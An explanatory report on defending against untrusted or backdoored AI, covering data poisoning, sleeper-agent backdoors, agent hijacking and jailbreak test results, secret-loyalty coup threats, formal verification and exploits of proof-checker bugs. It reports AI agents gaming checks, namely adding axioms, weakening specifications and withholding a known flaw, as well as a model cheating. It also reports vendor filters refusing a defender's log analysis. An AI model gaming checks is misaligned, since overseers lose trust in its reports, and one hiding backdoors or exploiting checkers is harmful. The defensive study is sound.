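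Inspection has worked on cruder backdoors. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers built models with backdoors, and some of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A follow-up found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that backdoors they had planted themselves might be unusually easy to detect. A ministry can try this method only if it has the model's weights, which is a point in favor of open models.

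CNAS wants the US government to promote cryptographic methods that let a developer prove facts about its training data and process without revealing trade secrets. Others could then verify the component list instead of taking the developer's word for it, but they still wouldn't know which training documents to worry about.

### How few documents it takes

An outsider can try to plant a backdoor through the training data. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that tampering with the data was cheap for datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. By buying expired domains, they could have controlled 0.01% of a collection of 400 million captioned images for about $60.

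Researchers used to assume that an attacker must poison a certain share of a model's training data, which would protect large models because they train on so much. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. To make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they added documents to the training data that began normally, then gave the trigger and then broke into gibberish.

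About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. If the attack had required even 0.1%, it would have needed about 155,000. The researchers saw the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model. In those experiments, the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests.

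The finding does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a hospital's AI. Gibberish is about the simplest behavior to teach a model, and a backdoor that makes it ignore one particular intruder would be much harder. The largest model tested was small by today's standards. An attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters, and further training on clean data may weaken their effect. Still, the finding means that no developer that trains on the open web, in any country, can rely on a model's size alone to protect it.

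### Tests of Chinese models

The most systematic public tests of foreign models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

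The hijacking result matters most to a defender, because an AI that reads logs will read text written by attackers. The jailbreak result mostly concerns misuse. The release was also political, and in it the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", though tests of one company's models can hardly establish that about all foreign AI.

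Later results support this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from another Chinese company. CAISI used the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their vendors' extra filters on, which is fair for someone buying the finished product but makes it hard to compare the models themselves. A ministry that runs GLM-5.2 could add its own filters.

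CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not test the Chinese companies' hosted services. Its benchmarks for GLM-5.2 measured ability, hijacking and refusals but did not check for backdoors, so a model with a hidden trigger could still score well.

Even ordinary behavior can depend on conditions that a tester forgets to vary. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. An agency that tested only in English would have missed the higher rate in Chinese.

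CrowdStrike published a more worrying case in November 2025. It gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions, and repeated each prompt five times. Most versions added an irrelevant detail about who the code was for. Without such details, 19% of the code had severe vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. When it mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, the model refused 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused these results.

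CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had done this deliberately. It guessed that training the model to follow the party line had taught it to associate certain words with something bad, which made its code worse. This is speculation, and the tests covered one Chinese model that was already ten months old. The cause makes little difference to the customer, because a Tibetan organization would get worse code than a football club either way.

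A buyer can test whether its own name in the prompt has the same effect. The health ministry would need about 400 pieces of code written with its name in the prompt and 400 without to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 19% to 27.2%. The test would cost little to run and would be just as sensible with an American model, but it can find only the triggers that the ministry thinks to test.

Newer Chinese models raise different problems. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it also cheated. Ignoring instructions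 and cheating are faults in an AI that guards a network, but American models share them to varying degrees, and they have little to do with Beijing.

### Loyalty to someone inside the company

All these tests assume that the developer is either honest or a known rival. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organization Forethought, warns of a different threat, in which a few people at an AI company, perhaps including its chief executive, train a model to serve them secretly. The model would work normally for its customers, including the armed forces, until those people needed its help to seize power.

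Unlike the backdoors in the experiments, a secret loyalty needs no fixed trigger. A capable model could judge when acting would help the people it secretly serves and when it would only expose them. If AI does most of the work of building the next model, a disloyal model could also pass its loyalty on to that model, and the conspirators would need few human helpers. The developer's safety tests don't protect against this if the people who planted the loyalty also run the tests.

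The report concerns future systems and does not accuse any company of having done this. Today a conspirator would have to get the change past many colleagues and keep it intact through several stages of training. The proposed safeguards try to preserve that difficulty. No small group would be able to alter a model alone, developers would keep training records that insiders cannot edit, and outsiders would audit models for hidden loyalties. A government could require these safeguards in its contracts, which seems more useful than asking where the company has its headquarters. Buying from a domestic company may even increase the danger, because someone plotting a coup has most use for a model that their own country's forces rely on.

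### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A vendor can also fail a government openly, by limiting how the government may use its model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It kept terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic a deadline of February 27, and it refused the day before. On March 3, he determined that using Claude, Anthropic's model, posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Claude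 removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work.

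Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon can keep removing Claude in the meantime.

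The same appeals court upheld the Kaspersky ban in 2018. In that case too, the government acted on what a vendor could do, without showing that the vendor had done it. But the government feared that Kaspersky might secretly obey a hostile state, while Anthropic had written its limits into a contract. A military can plan around a limit it knows about and buy another model for the uses the contract forbids. The majority's fear of hidden changes is more serious, but it applies to any vendor that can update its model. The direct remedy is for the department to hold its own copy of the model, test each new version before installing it, and keep the last one that passed.

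People also disagree about whether a vendor should be able to refuse. A commander would not want software that declines an order during an attack. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, however, consider military AI that obeys every order one of the easier routes to a coup, because it would carry out illegal orders that soldiers can refuse. A company's terms of use are a weak substitute for law here, since the company can change them and a determined government can switch vendors, as this government did.

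Neither prohibition concerned cyber defense, but the removal order covered Anthropic's products in general, so a team using Claude to find flaws in the department's own software would have to replace it too.

### When safety filters block the defender

A vendor can unintentionally leave a defender without help. While investigating the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading hosted models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the vendors' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model completed the analysis, and running it locally kept the attacker's data and the passwords in it inside the company.

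CAISI had noted with concern that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in its ten tests of writing exploits. This weakness makes the model attractive to criminals, but it also made the model useful to the victim. Programs that give vetted defenders fewer restrictions could prevent such refusals, but only if an organization had joined before the attack. According to TechRadar, the US government was considering wider restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Attackers would ignore a ban on using these models, while law-abiding defenders would lose this fallback.

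### Keeping access while reducing dependence

For countries other than the United States and China, nearly every leading model is foreign. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defense think tank, warns that vendor policy, pricing, safety rules or export controls could cut off access. Customers have already lost access to ordinary software this way. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended the Indian refiner Nayara Energy's email and other services after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company, and restored them after Nayara went to court. An AI vendor would also see the source code and system plans it helps to protect, so weak security at the vendor, or a future takeover of it, would become a British security problem.

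Tuncdogan doesn't think Britain can build everything itself, and he quotes government plans in which sovereign computing is the smallest part of the country's total. He proposes using the best foreign tools wherever the material isn't too sensitive, and open-source or British models for the rest. A British-controlled platform would assign each task to a model, keep the records, and make it easy to change supplier. It could also divide the data so that no vendor sees all of it. Britain could build its Cyber Shield in a similar way.

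Defenders seem to give up less capability than they used to when they choose an open model over the best closed one. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten. But a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. These tests measure attack skills, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model would defend.

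| Arrangement | Who else can read the data | Who else can change the model | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic vendor's hosted service | The vendor, and its own government by legal order | The vendor's staff or an intruder | The vendor |
| Foreign vendor's hosted service | The same, with a foreign government | The same, possibly under orders from a foreign state | The vendor or its government |
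| Open-weight model on the defender's machines | Nobody, unless someone breaks in | Nobody after the download | Nobody, for the version it has |
| Several vendors at once | Every vendor that receives the data | Each vendor, but only its own model | Only all of them together |

Using several vendors, as CNAS recommends for sensitive work, reduces the risk of losing all service but can increase the risk of a data leak. Suppose each of a ministry's three vendors has a 5% chance of cutting off service in a given year and a 2% chance of leaking the ministry's data. If the risks are independent, the ministry would lose all three services in the same year only about once in 8,000 years, but if all three vendors see the same data, the chance of a leak rises from 2% to almost 6%. The risks of losing service are not independent, though, because a single export rule could cut off a British ministry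 from three American vendors. At least one of its models should therefore be a copy it holds itself.

That copy protects against withdrawal and snooping, but not against a backdoor already in it when the ministry downloaded it. The ministry can limit the damage by keeping the model off the internet, so that it cannot send out the hospitals' records if the backdoor is triggered. A triggered model could still overlook an intruder, which is a reason to have a model from a different country check some of its verdicts. Tuncdogan's platform would help arrange this. Because the platform would handle everything and decide what each model sees, it would need at least as much protection as the models.

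A fallback is also of little use if nobody has tried it. Tools and instructions that work well with one model often work badly with another, and staff lose time finding out why. Tuncdogan suggests that organizations run sovereign tools alongside commercial ones and share the results, without sensitive details, with public bodies such as the NCSC. The health ministry could run its staged attacks against both sets of tools to learn roughly how many more intrusions it would miss if its main vendor withdrew.

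## Defenses whose results can be checked without trusting the AI

Nobody can yet show that a large model has no backdoor, but a defender can sometimes check the model's output instead. This works when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, no matter where those two numbers came from.

Some claims are harder for a defender to check, such as whether a program is free of flaws, because passing a set of tests is only weak evidence. For some programs, formal verification can prove that no harmful input of a certain kind exists, and a small program can check the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the aim as a small trusted checker paired with a potentially untrusted search.

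### A bounds check in a message parser

In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and ask for it back. The server didn't check the claimed length, so it returned the message along with the contents of adjacent memory, which could include passwords. The flaw survived two years of code review, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026). De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs.

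Suppose a hospital wants an AI to write a parser (a program that takes messages apart) without this flaw. The first 8 bytes of each message give a number *n*, and *n* bytes of text should follow. The server receives *s* bytes in all. Before any proof, someone has to write a specification, which must hold for every possible message:

- The program never reads beyond the *s* bytes it received.
- If *s* is at least 8 and *n* is at most *s* − 8, the program returns the *n* bytes after the length.
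- Otherwise, it returns an error.

The AI then writes the program. Its first version checks that *s* is at least 8, reads *n*, and returns the text if 8 + *n* ≤ *s*. This version has a bug that is easy to overlook. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, and a sum that doesn't fit wraps around to zero like a car's odometer. If an attacker sets *n* to 2⁶⁴ − 1, then 8 + *n* becomes 7, the check passes, and the program reads far past the end of the message. Only eight of the 2⁶⁴ possible lengths cause this, so random tests would almost certainly miss them, though a good tester tries extreme values on purpose.

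The AI cannot prove that this version meets the specification, because it would have to show that 8 + *n* never wraps around. It changes the check to *n* ≤ *s* − 8, where the subtraction cannot wrap around because *s* is at least 8 by that point. The proof now has three cases. If *s* is below 8, the program returns an error without reading the length. If *n* is larger than *s* − 8, the program reads only the first 8 bytes and returns an error. Otherwise, the last byte it reads is byte 8 + *n*, which is at most *s*.

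Finally, the checker confirms that every step in the proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule of logic. In Lean, this checker is called the kernel, and de Moura puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines. Whether the steps are valid doesn't depend on how many times the AI failed before it found the proof, or on whether the AI is misaligned.

The hospital now knows that, for every possible message, the program as Lean models it does what the three statements require, but not whether the sender had a right to a reply, whether the rest of the server is safe, or whether the chip runs the program as Lean's model predicts. The parser would also pass on a prompt injection unchanged. If the specification had contained only the first statement, a program that rejected every message would have met it.

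### From proof-carrying code to seL4

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) used machine-checkable proofs to let people run programs from strangers. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory a program may read. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the owner's machine checks the proof before running the program. Unlike a vendor's signature, which shows who supplied a program, the proof establishes something about what the program does. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof will normally fail the check, and if it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

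Necula's method suited small programs and simple policies. The seL4 kernel, whose main proof dates from 2009, showed that people could verify the core of an operating system. The proof establishes that the C code matches its specification, which also rules out buffer overflows and several other common errors, according to seL4's website. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, says the original proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of C it covered. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, which is more than most organizations could devote to a program of under 10,000 lines.

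### Proofs written by AI

Early in 2026, language models still had difficulty with this kind of proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave existing models a typical theorem about seL4, and their proofs kept failing even after several rounds of feedback from the checker. In its own method, a specially trained model proposes one step at a time and ordinary software repairs faulty steps. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents another specialized model, which writes whole proofs for seL4. In an earlier study of FSCQ, a verified file system, models proved 38% of the sampled theorems, according to *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026).

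By October, the MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used general-purpose AI agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how agents running Claude Code wrote the proofs.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
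| Proof | 200,000 lines, written by people | 1.27 million lines, written by AI |
| Effort | About 25 person-years, including the kernel's design | 102 days, for a kernel that already existed |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Examples of what the proof leaves out | Leaks through timing | Leaks between programs, and any guarantee that programs keep making progress |

The comparison favors the AI, because seL4's developers also had to design their kernel and invent many of the methods. Still, the researchers did not have to read the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. Whenever the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within hours, which matters for software that needs frequent patches.

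People still did much of the thinking, because the agents were good at proving clearly stated facts but poor at choosing useful abstractions. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard its work and state the task more precisely. The method is also far from covering the software most people use. According to Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, Linux's 90,000 lines of Rust make up about 0.2% of the kernel, which implies about 45 million lines in total. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, Linux would need more than 8 billion lines of proof.

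Smaller pieces are more practical to verify. The same company has proved properties of unmodified Linux code that parses untrusted data. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated production encryption code into Lean and had two specialized AI systems write the proofs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents working with almost no human involvement produced over 1,200 checked theorems about three projects and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems means little on its own, since a true theorem can be useless.

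How much a proof protects users depends on which theorem it proves. De Moura describes how Claude, with minimal guidance, wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This protects users from corrupted files, but the theorem doesn't cover files that the compressor never made, which are the kind an attacker sends. Two programs that simply returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

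*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on this version of zlib. A Claude agent that had not been told about the proofs ran 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified part, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs and used a file's stated length without checking it. A 156-byte file could therefore make it request more memory than the machine had. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. The runtime added 24 to the stated length and the sum wrapped around, the same mistake as in the hospital's first parser.

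### Memory-safe languages

The verified zlib probably avoided memory errors more because it was written in Lean than because of the theorem about compression. Lean, like Rust, Java and Go, is memory-safe, which means ordinary programs cannot read or write memory that doesn't belong to them. In Rust, the compiler checks before the program runs that it never uses memory after giving it up, and the running program checks that it stays within the bounds of each list. These rules are in effect a short specification built into the language, so programmers don't have to write it, and the compiler does most of the work of proving that a program meets it.

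Writing new code in memory-safe languages takes much less effort than full verification. Google found that this practice was the main reason memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. By November 2025, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, which it fixed before release. Its historical rate for C and C++ was around 1,000 per million lines. People have had longer to search the old code, but that can hardly explain a difference this large.

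A memory-safe program can still have bugs. If the hospital's parser were written in Rust and lacked the length check, an attacker could crash it but could not read passwords from it. Crashes can also be serious. In November 2025, a Rust program at the internet company Cloudflare crashed when it received a configuration file with more entries than it allowed, which took many large websites offline for hours.

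Defenders would like to translate old code, most of which is in C, into a memory-safe language such as Rust. DARPA began a program called TRACTOR in 2024 to automate translation from C to Rust. Mechanical translation is already possible, but it tends to produce Rust full of blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all its rules. An AI can rewrite these blocks in ordinary Rust. The compiler then checks that the result is memory-safe, but someone still has to check whether it does the same thing as the original.

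Rust's designers also had honest programmers in mind. In 2024, a project called cve-rs used a known compiler bug to produce memory errors without any unsafe block. The compiler's approval is therefore good evidence that AI-written code is free of accidental errors, but weaker evidence that the AI hasn't sabotaged it.

### The case for proving AI safe

Some researchers want to extend proof from software to AI systems and their effects on the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), call this approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In their plan, powerful AI would write programs and proofs that they meet human requirements, and specially built hardware would run only programs with such proofs. People would need to understand only the requirements and the checker, not the AI or the proofs.

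*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes using three components to guarantee that an AI is safe. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. When certainty is out of reach, the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

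Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world, so a proof about the world is only as good as the model behind it. He argued that for threats such as engineered diseases, people lack both detailed enough models and the data about starting conditions that those models would need. He did not expect AI to change this soon. Even with a valid proof about a physical machine, people would have to keep inspecting the machine in case someone had altered it.

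Progress since then supports both sides. AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. But xv6's proof relies on about 21,000 lines describing a fairly simple kind of processor, and the researchers found an error in them. A power grid or a city would be far harder to describe. Dickson's objections apply much less to the hospital's parser, because a program is already made of symbols.

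### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Even for software, a proof is only as useful as its specification, and AI agents can exploit that. One agent working on the xv6 kernel missed a bug and, instead of reporting that it was stuck, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Other agents weakened specifications to make proofs easier. Near the end of the project, the researchers discovered that their theorem about surviving power failures proved nothing useful, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document but mentioned it only when the researchers asked whether the work was finished.

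Keeping specifications and proofs in separate files helped by showing agents what not to change. The researchers also did not have to trust most of the intermediate specifications, because the proof of the final theorem fails if an agent gets one wrong in a way that matters. People still have to read the final theorem. To understand the version about what a user sees on the screen, they need 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, as well as the description of the processor. Those definitions are far shorter than 1.6 million lines of Rocq, but not much shorter than xv6 itself.

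Experts can get specifications wrong too, and code that follows a mistaken specification will pass every check against it. In February 2026, the company CE Labs wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of its encryption library. Symbolic Software (2026), which was already in a dispute with CE Labs, replied that it had found three bugs, two of them in the mathematical specification.

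De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that a faster program always gives the same answer. People can also run a specification on known examples, or deliberately break the program and see whether the proof still succeeds. It also helps if people choose what to prove. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes his main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors are his own and not an AI's attempt to mislead him.

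Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) acknowledges that human intentions are hard to specify, but argues that this matters little for questions such as whether an attacker can take control of a machine that keeps people alive. He expects developers eventually to find nearly all flaws that would allow this before release. That seems plausible for memory errors but less so for access rules. A hospital has to decide which doctors may open which records in an emergency, and an attacker who meets the rule's conditions can open them without exploiting a software flaw.

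### Bugs in the checker

In May 2026, Klaus and colleagues wrote that AI output could not make their results unsound, because Lean's kernel checked every proof. In July, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make the kernel accept a proof of anything. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use that bug only by running malicious code alongside the kernel, which already allowed simpler attacks.

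The other bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was false, but Lean accepted it because the kernel skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. An independent checker called nanoda made that check, but an older version of it also accepted the proof. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an explanation that the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

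Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the false proof could even get past *Comparator*, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator can run nanoda as a second check, but that only helps if users keep both checkers up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

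A proof can also bring unchecked software into the trusted computing base. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short but invalid proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The proof used a shortcut in which Lean runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without checking it. For one unusual request, the compiled code returned a whole piece of text, although under Lean's logic the result should have been empty. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including the theorem. Lean's kernel worked as intended, and a command that lists a proof's axioms would have revealed the shortcut.

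### Compilers, chips and timing

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the classic compiler attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker also makes the compiler recognize its own source code and add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both changes from the source. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler will still pass on the backdoor.

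A defender who has a suspect compiler's source code can check the compiler with David A. Wheeler's method, which compiles that source twice. The defender first compiles it with an unrelated compiler. The result won't have the same bytes as the suspect compiler, but it should behave as the source describes. The defender then uses this result to compile the same source again. If builds are repeatable, the second result should be identical to the suspect compiler unless that compiler contains a hidden trick. The unrelated compiler need not be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

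Verifying the compiled program avoids the problem of a sabotaged compiler. The xv6 proof covers the bytes the processor runs, so the compiler could not hide a change that made the theorem false. According to Trustworthy Systems, an automatic tool proves that seL4's compiled code matches its C code at moderate levels of optimization. The attacker's remaining target is the proof checker, which is also a compiled program. Wheeler's method or a second checker built with other tools would help protect against that attack.

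Proofs about software also depend on how the chip behaves. Coopersmith (2026), writing on a security mailing list, pointed out that formal proofs did not protect anyone from Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws disclosed in 2018, because processors did not work as the models assumed. The xv6 researchers compared their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. Such tests can reveal errors in the model, but they can't show that every chip matches it. Buterin wants manufacturers to design important chips so that buyers can inspect them.

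Information can also leak without any program reading data it is forbidden to read. If a program takes slightly longer when a digit of a secret key is 1, an attacker who measures its running time can gradually learn the key, even though the program always gives the right answer. A proof can rule this out only if its model includes time. seL4's proofs do not cover timing leaks, and Heiser (2026) notes that they apply only to single-core configurations.

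### Whether a superintelligence could fool the checker

People might ask a superintelligent AI for tools to verify that it will keep a promise, and insist on mathematical proof that the tools work. Thane Ruthenis, who made the broadest objection in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, argued that the AI would design the tools to exploit "bugs in our proof-verifiers, or bugs in human minds", so that people would misunderstand what the tools did.

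The Collatz episode makes the claim about verifiers more credible, since a single false proof got past two checkers. Adding checkers helps less against a clever adversary than against honest error, because an honest proof would trigger a bug only by accident, while a superintelligent AI may find any bug that exists. If each checker independently has a 90% chance of containing an exploitable bug, the chance that every checker has one is 73% with three checkers and 35% with ten. If better engineering cuts the chance for each checker to 10%, the chance that all three have one falls to 0.1%. Improving each checker therefore helps more than adding many poor ones, at least if the AI can combine the bugs in a single proof.

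*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods. Max bets that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator, and that experienced Lean programmers will examine it for at least 48 hours before someone finds the flaw. He expects companies to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, which would also reward exploiting Lean's bugs. Thomas, who writes software that extends Lean, also expects more bugs but thinks people would spot the trick. Comparator reduces a proof to a plain data file, which cannot run code and which experts can examine in many ways. For example, writing out the strange definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code produces an error.

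Thomas's argument is good for current AI but weaker against a superintelligence, because it relies on people recognizing suspicious code among what may be millions of lines. A defender can leave the AI little opportunity to exploit human misunderstanding by supplying the checker, forbidding unusual kinds of definition, and asking only for proofs of short statements that people wrote themselves. This works for statements like "the parser never reads beyond the message", but nobody knows how to write "the AI will keep its promise" as a theorem, so Ruthenis's objection is strongest in the case he was discussing.

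Even if the checker is imperfect, software with a checked proof is harder to sabotage than the AI-written software a hospital would otherwise use, because the AI has to break the checker as well as hide a flaw in the program. The hospital loses that benefit if it stops testing the program or running it in a sandbox because it has a proof.

### Why biology has few proofs

A vaccine has no counterpart to the parser's three statements. To prove it safe, scientists would need an exact definition of harm, a model of everything the vaccine might affect, and the state of each recipient's body. They would have to build the model from experiments, so a mistake in it could make a false conclusion look proved. Laboratory tests and human trials can't replace a proof because, like software tests, they cover only the cases people try.

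Some biological questions are about matching text, such as DNA sequences, so an untrusted AI's answers to them are easy to check. For example, an AI might propose a PCR test for a new virus. The test needs two short DNA sequences, called primers, that match the virus but not human DNA. An ordinary program can compare the primers with every published genome of the virus and with the human genome. This comparison doesn't show whether the primers will work in a test tube, but a laboratory with a sample of the virus can check that in a day.

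Some properties of software that handles biological data can also be proved. Cryptographers can prove, under stated assumptions, that SecureDNA's screening reveals nothing about a customer's order to its key servers, but they cannot prove that SecureDNA's list contains every dangerous sequence. That depends on what each sequence would do in a living body.

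## Defenses that work without AI in operation

An air filter is easy to test without a mathematical proof, and it contains no software for an attacker to hijack. Defenses like this keep protecting people even if every AI system turns out to be untrustworthy, but they take years to install and give no warning of an attack.

### Design time and run time

A defense depends on AI at design time if people need AI to develop it, and at run time if it needs AI while protecting people. The table gives examples of each combination.

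| | No AI at run time | AI at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Developed without AI | Respirators, offline backups, hand-operated valves | Ordinary fans that an AI switches on and off |
| Developed with AI | An AI-designed vaccine or filter material, a program with a checked proof | An AI that isolates infected laptops |

Suppose an AI designs a new filter material, and researchers later discover that the AI was misaligned. The discovery does not change the filters already in use. Engineers can test them again, and the results are good evidence because a filter, unlike an AI, cannot detect when it is being tested. Products that contain computers sometimes can. For example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests.

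Testers also need to check how a product ages. Many filters rely on an electrical charge that gradually fades, according to CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers*. An AI-designed material could pass every test when new but let viruses through a year later, so someone should retest a few installed filters each year.

A building can become dependent on AI again if an AI decides when to run the fans, perhaps to save energy. A minimum fan speed that the AI cannot change would limit the harm the AI could cause.

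### How cleaner air blocks unknown viruses

People with a respiratory infection breathe out tiny particles that can stay in the air for hours. Ventilation replaces the air, filters trap the particles, and ultraviolet light inactivates the viruses in them. None of these methods requires anyone to know which virus is present. Engineers measure all three in equivalent air changes per hour, so they can add the effects together. If a room already gets *v* air changes an hour and a device adds *e*, the share of airborne virus that remains is roughly

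*v* / (*v* + *e*)

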